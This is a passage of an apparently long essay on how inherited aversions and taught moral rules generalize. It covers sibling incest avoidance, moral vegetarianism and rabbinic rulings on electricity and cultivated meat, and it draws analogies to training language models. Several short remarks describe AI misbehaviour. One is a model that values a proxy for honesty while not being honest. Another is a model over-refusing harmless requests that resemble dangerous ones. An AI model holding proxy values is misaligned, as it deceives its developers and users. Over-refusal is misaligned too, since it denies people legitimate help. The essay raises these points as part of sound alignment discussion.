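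All the minor marriages had low status, so low status cannot explain why age at adoption mattered. Longer ill-treatment could explain it, and so could more years of thinking of each other as siblings. Fertility rose sharply when the husband was eight years older than his wife, which favours Westermarck, because such a husband was less likely to have played with her but was no less a brother to her. Fertility fell again for larger gaps, but Wolf had data on few of those marriages. Shor and Simchai note that couples in minor marriages still had more than four children on average, so growing up together seems to have reduced their desire without ending it.

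The other famous evidence comes from the kibbutzim, Israel's collective farming communities, which until about the 1980s raised children from birth in groups of the same age. The children ate, bathed and slept in a communal house and visited their parents for two to four hours each afternoon. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people raised this way. Later accounts of his work give 14 marriages within a peer group, or 0.5%, and none between people who had been together throughout their first six years. The abstract of his original 1971 paper, as reproduced in the online database PsychTable, gives no marriages within peer groups. The two counts may use different definitions, since most of the 14 couples had not been together from early childhood. Luo reports that eight couples had joined the same group after the age of six, and 12 after the age of three, so the same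 marriages could support a cutoff earlier than six.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the number. Shepher thought that chance would have produced a rate of about 4% in small groups. John Hartung re-analysed the data in 1985 and found that the actual rate was close to the rate expected given how many other partners were available. Marriage is also a poor measure of attraction, because most kibbutz members served in the army before marrying and met other people there. Shepher believed that the adults welcomed marriages between peers, but his evidence was one parent's joke, and several other researchers found that adults discouraged romance within the group.

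### What kibbutz members said they felt

Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people from 22 kibbutzim who had spent at least their first six years with the same peers. Just over half remembered being attracted to at least one of them. Another 43% had been indifferent, and only two people, both women, described an aversion. Few had acted on the attraction, and only three had had a full sexual relationship with a peer. They most often said they held back because they did not want to damage the group. Shor and Simchai therefore think that avoidance comes largely from social cohesion, because a failed romance harms everyone in a small group that nobody can leave.

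Lieberman and Thalma Lobel came to the opposite conclusion in 2012, after surveying 49 people who grew up in kibbutzim. On a scale from −10 to 10, the men rated sex with their female peers at about −2 in one sample and −1.4 in the other, and the longer they had lived with a woman, the less appealing they found her. The women's ratings didn't fit that conclusion, since the longer they had lived with a man, the more appealing they found him.

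In *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2015), Shor, one of the interviewers, compared the two studies and found them less contradictory than they look. If a man grew up with seven girls and was drawn to one but put off by the other six, Shor and Simchai would have counted him as attracted, while Lieberman and Lobel, who averaged over all his peers, would have given him a negative score. The interviews were mainly about adolescence, whereas the survey asked adults how they felt now, often years after the group had broken up. Neither study measured how the same people felt about acquaintances they had not grown up with, so it is hard to know whether attraction to one peer in seven is high or low.

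Both studies found that people felt far more strongly about sex with siblings than with peers. Lieberman and Lobel's participants rated acts from 1, the most wrong, to 10, the least. Sex between a brother and sister averaged 3.8, and sex between two kibbutz classmates 8.9. Yet these people had spent much more of their childhood with their classmates than with their siblings. Shor takes this as evidence for the power of the taboo. The newborn cue could also have contributed, since a child might have seen her mother with a new baby in the afternoons. But participants were rating how wrong the acts were, which is what a taught rule is about, so Shor is probably right that the rule accounts for much of the gap.

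The Taiwanese marriages are fairly good evidence that growing up together weakens attraction, though the kibbutz interviews provide good evidence that it does not reliably produce disgust. The inherited part of sibling avoidance is probably weaker than Westermarck's modern supporters believe, and for most people much of the avoidance comes from having the concept of a sibling.

### The rule in new situations

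A rule against sex with siblings applies to any two people with the same parents, even if they have never met. A brother and sister who first meet as adults have had neither of Lieberman's cues, so their aversion should be weak or missing, but the rule applies to them as soon as they know they are siblings.

People who have learned the prohibition do not always obey it. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the incest conviction of a German man who had grown up in an adoptive family, found his biological family in his twenties, and had four children with his sister. The judges readily considered the two siblings, although they had grown up apart. The couple also knew they were siblings, but had a relationship anyway.

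A sperm donor may have dozens of children who live in the same region and know nothing of each other. Nobody who taught the taboo in earlier centuries could have had this situation in mind. A CNN report of February 2024, cited by the law firm Fox Rothschild, described accidental incest after fertility fraud, in which doctors secretly used their own sperm to treat patients. One woman in the report learned from a DNA test that a former boyfriend was her half-brother.

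Some donor-conceived people now ask a new partner to take a DNA test before the relationship becomes serious. In Britain, they can also ask the fertility regulator, the HFEA, whether its records show that they are related to a partner. The aversion could never lead anyone to make these checks, because if a person feels no disgust towards a stranger, it gives her no reason to investigate. But someone who understands what a half-sibling is can realize that the stranger might be one and look for evidence, including kinds that did not exist when she learned the prohibition.

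How well the prohibition works depends on the evidence people have about who their relatives are. One British register matches people conceived before 1991 with donors and half-siblings. According to the University of Manchester's *Sperm and Egg Donation and online DNA Testing*, the register tests few genetic markers, sometimes gives false results, and can only find relatives who have also joined. Commercial databases reach further. HFEA's *Commercially available home DNA testing and matching websites* warns that people can combine the results with social media to trace relatives who never took a test. Two partners who both take a good test can compare their results directly, but until someone thinks of doing this, neither the prohibition nor the aversion helps half-siblings who don't know they are related.

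### When the rule is wider than its biological function

Around the eleventh century, the Catholic Church banned marriage between relatives up to the seventh degree, which meant as far as sixth cousins. The expected share of genes that two cousins have in common through descent from one pair of ancestors is

r = (1/2)^(2n+1)

where n is 1 for first cousins, 2 for second cousins, and so on. First cousins share an eighth, third cousins 1/128, and sixth cousins 1/8,192. For full siblings the figure is a half. A ban on marrying sixth cousins therefore prevents almost no inbreeding, and hardly anyone could have named all the people it covered. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council reduced the limit to third cousins. It defended the number four partly on the grounds that the body contains four humours.

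The Church also treated baptism as a source of kinship. A man could not marry his goddaughter or her mother, and his children could not marry his godchildren, even if the couple shared no recent ancestor. If the function of the incest taboo is to prevent unhealthy children, these bans did not serve that function.

But that may not be the only function, or even the main one. Some anthropologists, including Edward Tylor and Claude Lévi-Strauss, thought incest rules spread because they made families marry outsiders and so gain allies. A wide ban might do this very well. Others thought the rules kept the peace within the household. The anthropologist Jack Goody suggested the Church benefited, because people with fewer possible spouses were more likely to die without heirs and leave it their land. So whether the medieval rules went too far depends on which of these explanations is right.

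Teaching can also produce the opposite rule. The encyclopedia entry *Incest* describes ruling families in Egypt and Polynesia that encouraged marriage between brothers and sisters to keep wealth within the family. A prince who married his sister did what his teachers intended, but the marriage put their children's health at risk.

### Scoring the aversion and the rule

According to the table, the inherited aversion and the taught prohibition have the same function, which is to prevent close relatives from having children together. The aversion is a drive, so only function applies to it.

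| Situation | Aversion, by function | Rule, by function | Rule, as its holder understands it | Rule, as its teachers intended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings who grow up together | Usually works | Works if obeyed | Applies | Applies |
| Unrelated children who grow up together | Misfires, at least in part | Rightly allows marriage | Does not apply, unless they think of each other as siblings | Did not apply in Taiwan, where parents arranged the marriages |
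| Siblings who meet as adults and know it | Weak or absent | Works if obeyed | Applies | Almost certainly applies |
| Donor half-siblings who do not know | Absent | Fails until they find out | No knowing breach | Probably applies, though few teachers thought of it |
| Medieval sixth cousins and godparents' families | Rightly absent, unless they grew up together | Forbids harmless marriages | Applies | Applies |

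The taught prohibition serves its function better than the inherited aversion when people grow up in unusual households, and worse when its teachers have made it too broad. The aversion works well in ordinary families, where the years two people have lived together are a good guide to how closely they are related. The correlation between the two was 0.71 even in the 2003 Californian sample, which included divorces and stepfamilies.

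The entries that read "works if obeyed" leave out how often people obey the rule when they lack the aversion, and there is no good estimate of this. Siblings who grow up together usually have both the rule and the aversion, so their behaviour cannot show how effective the rule is alone. Siblings who meet as adults would be a better test, but the couples who become known are mostly those who stayed together. Those who separated after finding out they were related may never have told anyone.

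### Sweeteners and adopted children

The desire for sweetness shows why a drive that fails to serve its original function may not trouble the person who has it. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies practically no calories, so someone who drinks a diet cola sweetened with it satisfies the desire without getting the calories it evolved to secure. She probably knows this and chose the drink for that reason, and she doesn't want her sense of taste to serve its original purpose.

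Parental love is a more serious case. Mattison, Seabright and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adopted daughters and adopted daughters-in-law in Taiwan* that adoption can look paradoxical from an evolutionary point of view, because the parents could have spent the same effort on children of their own. Adopting a relative's child is less puzzling, but many people adopt strangers' children and love them just as much. This is an error by the standard of inclusive genetic fitness, but hardly any adoptive parent would want it corrected, and most other people admire adoptive parents for it. Something similar may happen between adoptive siblings. Lieberman and colleagues found that, in 22 pairs where the older sibling was step or adoptive, the younger one was more generous the longer they had lived together.

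Parental love is more than a simple reflex, though. Science News' *Mother and Child Disunion*, an article on Wolf's later work, reports that 3,046 women in northern Taiwan had given away most of their 6,201 daughters by the time the girls were one. Minor marriage gave them a convenient way to do so, and in central and southern Taiwan, where the custom never caught on, most mothers kept their daughters. Other people's expectations can evidently affect whether a mother keeps her baby. Adoptive parents also usually make a deliberate commitment before they meet the child, so their love doesn't come purely from a drive either.

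### Whether the comparison is fair

The rule against sex with siblings follows kinship more closely than the aversion does. It covers siblings who grew up apart, who don't develop the aversion, and it does not apply to unrelated children who develop the aversion because they were raised together in a kibbutz or a Taiwanese farmhouse. This is limited evidence that ideals generalize better than drives, because part of the rule's advantage comes from the choice of standard. If the aversion is judged by its function of preventing sex between kin, reduced desire in a marriage between unrelated people is a failure. If it is judged by whether it responds to its cue, living together in childhood, the same reduced desire is a success, even though the cue was misleading in that household.

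The rule keeps some of its lead over the aversion when both are judged by function, as a fair comparison requires. This is because the concept "sibling" is about parentage, which is very close to what matters biologically, and people can find out new facts about parentage. The medieval Church taught a different concept of kinship, which included godparents and sixth cousins, and people who followed it faithfully did worse by the same measure. Understanding a concept lets people apply a norm to cases their teachers never saw, but if the teachers chose a bad concept, it also spreads their mistake to those cases.

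The DNA test example is encouraging for developers of language models. A model that understands what it is to mislead someone could check whether a true but selective answer would mislead, even if nobody had trained it on such answers. But a model could also apply a badly drawn rule conscientiously, as medieval bishops did. The example of adoptive parents is less reassuring for developers than it seems. People can be content with a drive that no longer serves its original function because they have no obligation to natural selection. Developers are in natural selection's position, but they care whether the values they produce are the ones they intended. A model that came to value some proxy for honesty might endorse that value as sincerely as parents endorse loving an adopted child, and still not be honest.

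## People who give up meat for moral reasons

Most vegetarians in Western countries grew up eating meat, and many of them liked it. The primatologist Jane Goodall says she gave it up after reading *Animal Liberation*, a 1975 book by the philosopher Peter Singer. In cases like hers, the argument comes before any disgust at meat. Converts can remember a time before they had either the rule against eating meat or the aversion to it, which most people who grew up with siblings can't do for incest.

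### Which comes first, the belief or the disgust

In *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997) use "moralization" to mean the process by which something morally neutral becomes a matter of right and wrong. They expected a moral conviction to change how people feel about meat more than a health reason would. In 1987 they surveyed about a hundred people who avoided meat or were reluctant to eat it, recruited through notices at the University of Pennsylvania and a nearby natural-food store. Thirty-six had begun for moral or ecological reasons but not for health, and 26 had begun for health but not for moral reasons.

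The questionnaire measured disgust in three ways. Participants said whether the thought of eating meat made them nauseous and how strongly they agreed that eating it was repulsive. They also imagined a soup they liked with a drop of meat broth added, too small to taste, and rated how much they would like it. On the combined scale, which has a maximum of a little over 13, moral vegetarians averaged 9.9 and health vegetarians 6.9. The two groups did not differ reliably in how much they liked the taste, smell, texture and appearance of meat. Psychologists distinguish distaste, a reaction to how a food tastes or smells, from disgust, a response to the idea of what the food is. Moral vegetarians seem to feel more disgust at meat than health vegetarians do, but not more distaste.

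The sample was small, and Nuijten (2025), in *Replicating the Moralization of Vegetarianism*, approved a plan to repeat the study with many more people. The replication team had found that Rozin and colleagues miscalculated their test statistics. After correction, the data no longer statistically support one of the original claims, apparently that moral vegetarians reject a wider range of animal foods. The difference in disgust is still clear when recalculated from the published averages.

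The participants' memories suggest that much of the disgust came after the decision. About 14% named disgust among their initial reasons for avoiding meat, while 53% agreed with it as a current reason. But other reasons became more common too. 22% had begun because meat causes animals to suffer, and 59% now agreed with that reason. Rozin and colleagues also cite interviews by Paul Amato and Sonia Partridge, in which only 12% of vegetarians gave dislike or repulsion as a cause of their conversion. Almost half had craved meat at some point. The cravings typically faded, and 82% eventually said they could not consider eating flesh again. However, cravings were as common among moral vegetarians as among health vegetarians, so time without meat may explain some of the change.

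A survey that questions each person once cannot show what caused what. Moral beliefs may produce disgust at meat, or people who already find meat disgusting may adopt a moral argument because it justifies what they feel. Someone who watches an animal being slaughtered may also acquire the belief and the disgust together, without either causing the other.

*Disgust Sensitivity and Meat Consumption* (Fessler et al., 2003) tested the idea that moral vegetarians' disgust at meat comes before their moral beliefs about it. If it does, people who are easily disgusted in general should eat less meat, and moral vegetarians should be unusually easy to disgust. Among the 945 adults surveyed, people who were more easily disgusted ate slightly more meat, if anything, and those who avoided meat for moral reasons were no more easily disgusted than other people who avoided it. The researchers concluded that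 moral vegetarians are disgusted by meat because of their beliefs.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. *Disgust Sensitivity And Meat Consumption*, a summary by the animal-advocacy research group Faunalytics, reports that both meat-eating and sensitivity to disgust declined with age, which could explain some of the link between them. A person can also be hard to disgust in general and still be revolted by a film about a slaughterhouse. The survey is evidence against the view that moral vegetarians are squeamish people who use a moral theory to justify their disgust, but it does not show that their disgust at meat came after their moral belief.

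Following people over time is a better way to find out how eating meat becomes a moral issue for them, as Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues did in three studies published in 2019. According to a reviewer of the planned replication, emotions such as disgust and guilt helped to explain who came to see meat as a moral matter, and so did thinking about what eating it implies about oneself. For some people, then, feelings help to produce the conviction. Rozin and colleagues had thought people could moralize meat either through a strong emotional experience or by reading a book about animal rights. Therefore, only vegetarians who were persuaded before they felt any revulsion are clear examples of concept-first value formation.

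### Teaching the argument to students

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether an argument about eating meat can change behaviour. They taught it to some students and not to others in four large introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Singer and Cokelet, who had both taught the ethics of eating meat, expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because in his earlier research ethics professors had behaved much like other professors.

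For one week of each course in 2017, about half the students studied the ethics of eating meat. They read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying meat does not justify the suffering of farmed animals, and discussed it in small groups for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms, and a third of them said they had watched all of it. The other students spent the week on an article by Singer about giving to charity. The courses enrolled 1,332 students, and the researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of them.

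The main comparison covered purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks and drinks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52% among the others. Only one student appeared to have become a vegetarian, so the fall came mainly from many students buying somewhat less meat. The researchers saw no sign of the effect fading and estimated that it lasted at least several weeks, though they had data on few later purchases.

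A second measure showed no difference between the groups. The researchers gave every student a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant, but only a third of the vouchers were used, and in each group 10% of the students who used one chose something without meat. With so few meals to compare, this test could have missed a difference of about six percentage points, which is close to the effect in the receipts. The result therefore fails to confirm the effect but is not strong evidence against it.

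Students' opinions changed as well. In a questionnaire about a week later, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. This change in opinion may explain little of the change in what students bought, because the correlation between a student's opinion and the share of meat in their later purchases was only −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation between students. Some students may have started to act on a belief they already held, while others may have found meat less appealing without reaching any view about it. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some told their students so, which may have made vegetarianism seem more normal.

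The same researchers tried to separate some of these influences in a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). This time 730 students read and discussed Rachels, but only half saw the film, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The researchers had purchase records for 113 students, far fewer than they had hoped, and compared them with 226 students who were not taking the courses.

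| Group | All purchases containing meat, before and after | Purchases of $4.99 or more containing meat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, discussion and film | 30% to 21% | 51% to 37% |
| Reading and discussion only | 30% to 25% | 50% to 47% |
| Students not on the courses | 31% to 30% | 52% to 53% |

The film made no detectable difference to what students said they believed. The share who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 56% among students who weren't shown the film, and from 35% to 51% among those who were. Its effect on purchases is harder to judge. Without the film, the fall in meat purchases was barely statistically significant across all purchases (p = 0.047), and there was no detectable fall among larger purchases. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think the film was unnecessary. They may be right, but the purchase data would fit almost as well if the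 argument had a small effect and the footage a larger one. Meat purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian, so the assistants' own diets seem to have mattered little.

Even without a film, a class discussion exposes students to more than an argument. At the end of each session, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39% did, but the share ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One teaching assistant said a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest. All the students had read the same article, so their classmates' behavior probably explains much of the variation between groups.

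It is not clear how long such changes last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study in which Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Bustamante followed 215 economics students at Occidental College for an academic year. Half the classes heard a roughly 55-minute talk on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. The share of their lunches and dinners that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the year. The talk mixed ethics with health, so it may have produced a weaker commitment than a purely moral argument would, but the study also followed students through a year of ordinary meals, which is a harder test than a few weeks.

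### What ethics professors do

If an hour's discussion can change what students buy, people who discuss such arguments for a living might be expected to eat much less meat. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 professors who specialized in ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The survey asked for their views on several moral questions before asking what they did themselves. An earlier draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), gives these results for the meat of mammals, such as beef and pork:

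| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating it as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Meals a week that included it, on average | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

The ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating meat, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Professors who disapproved of eating meat ate less of it, but 27% of them had still eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47% of those who did not disapprove.

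All these figures depend on what the professors reported, and some of them appear to have under-reported how much meat they ate. Among people who said they ate mammal meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the previous evening. Even if all those meals were in the evening, the figure should have been about 14%. But the tendency to under-report was about the same in all three groups, so it probably does not distort the comparison much.

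Schwitzgebel and Rust could check some other kinds of conduct. They sent the professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students. More than 80% of each group had said that it is wrong not to answer students' emails consistently. Among those who received all three, ethicists replied to 1.9 on average, other philosophers to 1.8 and professors from other departments to 1.9. They also gave each professor one point for each of seven kinds of good conduct, including donating blood, voting and not having eaten meat the evening before. Ethicists averaged 4.4 points, other philosophers 4.3 and professors from other departments 4.5.

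Ethicists seem to act on their moral views about meat, at least to some extent. In the original survey, they were twice as likely as professors outside philosophy to say they never ate it. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schönegger and Wagner, 2019) repeated the survey in German-speaking countries and found that vegetarianism was the only issue on which ethicists both held stricter views and reported behaving better. Neither survey shows that studying ethics caused these differences, since people who already care about animals may be more likely to become ethicists.

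*Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat* (2010), Schwitzgebel's blog post on the American survey, reports that 78% of respondents who never ate mammal meat called eating it bad, compared with 32% of those who sometimes ate it. Among those who did eat it, how bad they thought it was had little if any relationship to how much they ate. Apparently, some people who think eating meat is bad treat that belief as a rule for themselves, while others hold it only as an opinion. This matches the difference between a learned commitment and an understood idea, although a survey cannot show what turns one into the other.

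Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile the findings on professors with those on students. Professors may have already made, as students, whatever changes philosophy was going to inspire in them. Or people may mostly behave as their peers do, in which case a class can change what a student thinks her peers consider normal, while a professor's colleagues keep eating what they always have. The second explanation fits the varying pledge rates better, but it is less encouraging for the argument from human ideals, because it would mean that the moral argument changes people's opinions while much of the change in their conduct comes from their peers.

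The professors also show that people can understand a moral argument, accept its conclusion and still not act on it, even without the kind of brain damage that can separate moral knowledge from motivation. This does not directly threaten Wheaton's argument, because he relies on training to connect a model's concepts to its behaviour, and nobody trains professors based on what they eat. But it would be a mistake to judge a model's values by asking for its views, since the researchers learned something from the students' receipts that they could not have learned from the questionnaires.

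### Cultivated meat

Moral vegetarians learned their principle in a world where meat came from slaughtered animals. Cultivated meat does not have to. Producers take cells from an animal, which need not die, and grow them in a vat of nutrients. The product is meat, but the usual moral objection to meat may no longer apply. If vegetarians are following a principle, their judgment should depend on which principle it is. The reasons that Rozin and colleagues offered their participants lead to different answers:

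| Reason for avoiding meat | Strongly agreed in 1987 | Whether it applies to cultivated meat |
|---|---|---|
| It increases animals' suffering | 35% | Barely, if taking the cells is almost painless |
| It requires killing animals | 35% | No, unless the nutrients come from slaughtered animals |
| It violates animals' rights | 31% | Yes, if animals have a right not to be used at all |
| We demean ourselves by raising and killing animals for food | 19% | In part, if farmers still keep animals to supply cells |
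| It wastes resources | 38% | Depends on how much energy and feedstock production uses |

Whether a vegetarian has reason to refuse cultivated meat also depends on how it is made. Producers first grew it in serum from the blood of unborn calves, collected when pregnant cows are slaughtered. A vegetarian who objected to killing had good reason to refuse that meat. Some producers now do without the serum, so her objection does not apply to their products. A vegetarian who objects to any use of animals can consistently refuse both kinds.

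Matti Wilks and Clive Phillips surveyed American consumers for a 2017 paper and found that vegetarians and vegans were more likely than meat eaters to see benefits in cultivated meat compared with farmed meat, but less likely to want to try it. So at least some of them seem to have thought it was an improvement and still did not want to eat it.

Disgust could easily explain why a person who gave up meat for moral reasons would also refuse cultivated meat. Someone put off a bowl of soup by one drop of meat broth is reacting to what the drop is, and cultivated meat is still animal flesh. If her disgust came from the belief that killing animals is wrong, it may persist even though that belief gives her no reason to refuse cultivated meat. But the explanation may be more ordinary. She may have lost the taste for meat, have enough other things to eat, or distrust food grown in a vat, as many meat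 eaters do.

Rachels's argument gives people a reason to stop eating factory-farmed meat, but it doesn't oblige them to eat anything else. A student he persuaded could refuse cultivated meat for the rest of her life without contradicting it, so her willingness to eat it reveals little about how her principle generalizes. It would be more informative to ask whether she thinks other people do wrong by eating it, and then to ask again supposing that the cells came from a shed chicken feather and the nutrients came from plants. If suffering and killing are her only objections, she should then say that nobody does wrong. If she still condemns it, she may have a wider principle, and she should be able to say what else it forbids. If she can't, disgust is a likely explanation for her judgment.

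This test would not suit everyone who avoids meat. Rozin and colleagues point out that breaches of purity are more clearly a moral matter in Hindu India than in the United States. For someone who learned that flesh pollutes the person who eats it, the norm may be partly about disgust, and cultivated meat may be just as polluting. Religious authorities also have to decide whether the product counts as meat, which is a separate question from whether an animal suffered.

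Disgust probably helps many vegetarians keep their commitment, because they don't have to go over the argument every time they smell bacon. It becomes a problem when they use it to judge a new case, such as cultivated meat. Refusing to eat it harms no animals, but a vegetarian who campaigned to ban it because it revolted her might cause more animals to be killed, defeating her purpose in giving up meat. Training could produce something similar in a language model. A model trained to refuse requests for dangerous information may also refuse harmless requests that look similar. Developers can check for this by changing the facts that made a request dangerous, keeping the wording as similar as possible, and seeing whether the model still refuses.

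## Jewish law applied to electricity and cultivated meat

A vegetarian usually has to work out alone whether her principle covers cultivated meat, but an observant Jew can look up a ruling. Rabbis have argued for some two thousand years about how religious law applies to new cases, and they usually give their reasons and answer one another's objections. Their writings show in unusual detail how people apply the rules they were taught to situations that the people who wrote them could not have foreseen.

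The Bible forbids work on the Sabbath, which lasts from Friday evening until Saturday night, but barely defines work. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, lists 39 categories, including sowing, building and lighting a fire. According to *The Use of Electricity on Shabbat* (2025), each corresponds to a task in making or running the Tabernacle, the Israelites' portable shrine in the desert, because the Bible puts a command to keep the Sabbath next to its account of the construction. The categories don't depend on effort, so a man can carry chairs around his house until he is worn out without doing any of the 39, but he may not strike a match. Rabbis also distinguish biblical prohibitions, which they derive from the Bible, from rabbinic ones, which later sages added. They allow exceptions to the rabbinic ones more readily when someone has an urgent need.

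Children in observant families learn not to touch the light switch on the Sabbath years before they hear about the Tabernacle, whose construction is the traditional source of the categories of forbidden work. By contrast, the rabbis who first ruled on electric light had studied those categories for most of their lives before they had to decide which of them, if any, applied to a light bulb.

### Is a light bulb a fire?

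The Talmud, the main record of rabbinic debate about the Mishnah, does not mention electricity, but it does discuss heating metal. Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and jurist, ruled that heating a metal bar to temper it counts as lighting a fire. His contemporary Abraham ben David classed it as cooking, or as completing an object. An incandescent bulb heats a metal filament until it glows. According to Broyde and Jachter's (1991) survey of the rulings, most authorities therefore forbade switching one on because they classed it as lighting a fire, and a minority because they classed it as cooking or completing an object. A few objected that Maimonides had in mind someone who wants to change the metal, whereas a person who switches on a lamp only wants to see. They still thought that switching it on broke a rabbinic prohibition.

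This reasoning follows the mechanism closely, sometimes with odd results. Switching a bulb off breaks only a rabbinic prohibition, because the biblical ban on putting out a fire applies to people who want what the fire leaves behind, such as charcoal. Fluorescent and neon tubes have no glowing filament, so Broyde and Jachter conclude that they aren't fires. The same should be true of LEDs, which have replaced most filament bulbs, yet observant Jews don't switch those on either.

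Treating a bulb as fire can also help people fulfil a duty. Jewish households light lamps just before the Sabbath begins, and Sefaria's *Contemporary Halakhic Problems* lists several authorities who allowed electric bulbs for this. Yitzchak Schmelkes, one of the earliest of them, did not allow bulbs for Hanukkah lamps.

### Six reasons and a custom

A fan is harder to classify than a bulb because it produces no light and no useful heat. Authorities agree that people should not turn one on during the Sabbath, but Broyde and Jachter found six explanations for the prohibition, with objections to each. Many of the objections come from Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a Jerusalem rabbi.

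| Turning on an appliance is | Argument | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Creating something new | The Talmud forbids scenting one's clothes, because that makes something new, and Schmelkes thought starting a current was similar | People start and stop currents all day, and the sages never banned every kind of new creation |
| Building | Abraham Karelitz, known as the Chazon Ish, held that closing a circuit turns a useless wire into a working one | Closing a circuit is like closing a door, which nobody calls building |
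| Completing an object | An appliance is useless without current, as a watch is until someone winds it | The finishing act has to be permanent or take real effort |
| Lighting a fire | Switches give off sparks | Nobody intends the sparks, and some switches make none |
| Burning fuel | The power station may have to burn more | The effect is indirect, and someone else may be switching off at the same moment |
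| Cooking | The current heats the wires | Nobody means to soften the wires, and they soon return to their former state |

Despite these objections, Moshe Feinstein, one of the most influential American rabbis of the last century, thought that using a microphone counted as either building or completing an object (Din Online, 2019).

Auerbach rejected all six explanations and concluded that electricity is permissible on the Sabbath unless it causes something forbidden, such as cooking. He still told people not to use it without great need, partly because he was afraid that people who got used to switching on fans would switch on filament bulbs too. His other reason was that observant Jews had avoided electricity since its invention, with almost unanimous support from their rabbis. He thought people should keep this tradition even though he believed its premises were mistaken.

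A skeptic could say that the rabbis first felt that using electricity on the Sabbath was wrong and then looked for a category that would forbid it. Some evidence supports this. Broyde and Jachter know of no authority who forbids turning down the current in a solid-state appliance without switching it off, but observant households normally avoid that too.

But the reasons still matter, because they settle cases that the custom leaves open. When a plague was killing the chickens on a kibbutz, members asked Rabbi Shmuel David whether they could telephone a vet on the Sabbath. He thought Auerbach was probably right that no prohibition applied. If Schmelkes was right, the prohibition was only rabbinic, and the animals' suffering and the threat to the kibbutz's income could outweigh it. He therefore let them call, provided they used the telephone in an unusual way. If he had accepted Karelitz's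 view that closing a circuit is building, a biblical prohibition would have stood in the way.

Authorities also agree more easily on practice than on reasons because they have a rule for doubtful cases, which is to avoid any act that may break a biblical prohibition. Most authorities think Karelitz was wrong about building, but they still take his view into account, and anyone who thinks he might be right has a reason to leave the fan off. Such agreement shows that people were cautious, but it is only weak evidence that they understood the prohibition correctly. Similarly, a language model that always followed the strictest plausible reading of its instructions would be predictable, but its developers would learn little from its behavior about which reading it rated most likely to be correct.

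The judgment of this case depends on which of the three standards is used. The Mishnah's authors can't have intended anything about electric current, although a believer who regards God as the real teacher may think the law took it into account from the start. Most holders keep the rule as they understand it, even if they disagree about the reason for it. If the Sabbath's function is rest, the custom of avoiding electricity may have served it better than the reading Auerbach thought correct, because the custom now keeps people off their phones for a day.

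### Cultivated meat

Jewish dietary law raises three questions about cultivated meat: whether the first cells must come from a kosher species, whether someone must slaughter the animal before taking its cells, and whether the product counts as meat, which Jews may not eat with dairy. The second question arises because the law forbids eating flesh taken from a living animal.

Nevins (2017), in *The Kashrut of Cultured Meat*, answered all three for the Conservative movement, one of the main branches of American Judaism, whose law committee approved his ruling by 20 votes to 1. He compared the cells to eggs and milk, which are kosher only if the animal is, so cells from a pig can never become kosher food, however many times they divide. But he thought the ban on flesh from a living animal does not extend to meat grown from the original cells, because nobody eats the original cells themselves.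 *Lab-Grown Meat*, by Barmash, Megdal and Kornsgold, reprints a passage in which he accepts that the ban covers even a minute amount of such flesh, but cites an estimate that ten cells could grow into 50,000 tons of meat, so a given portion is very unlikely to contain any of the originals. A Jew who did swallow one would not be liable, because liability begins with a piece the size of an olive.

In January 2023 David Lau, then Israel's Ashkenazi chief rabbi, ruled on cultivated beef from the Israeli company Aleph Farms, which grows it from the cells of a cow embryo. According to Gross's *Kosher cheeseburgers?*, Lau reasoned that an embryo is separate from its mother, so the cells are not flesh from a living animal. He also reasoned that the cells are not food, so what grows from them is not meat. He classed the product as pareve, meaning neither meat nor dairy, like vegetables and eggs.

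Menachem Genack, who runs kosher certification at the Orthodox Union, the largest American certifier, told Time that Aleph's steak cannot be kosher. He judges the meat by the source of its cells and rules out even a microscopic amount taken from a living animal. In *High Steaks*, a 2024 interview in Jewish Action, he said the Union requires that the cow undergo kosher slaughter before its cells are taken. A vegetarian who objects to killing would instead want the cells to come from a living cow.

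Lau and Genack both accept the ban on eating part of a living animal, but they disagree about what "part" means. Ari Zivotofsky, a neuroscientist, and Joel Kenigsberg, a rabbi, explain the difficulty in The Jerusalem Post. Aleph washes a few-days-old embryo out of a cow's uterus. Shortly before, the egg belonged to the ovary, and shortly afterwards the embryo would have attached itself to the uterus. At either time, many authorities would count it as part of the cow. Lau treated the unattached embryo as a waste product, relying on a difficult passage of the Talmud and on the claim that most such eggs, even fertilized ones, never implant. His critics dispute both arguments. For most of Jewish history, nobody needed a concept of "part of an animal" precise enough to answer this question.

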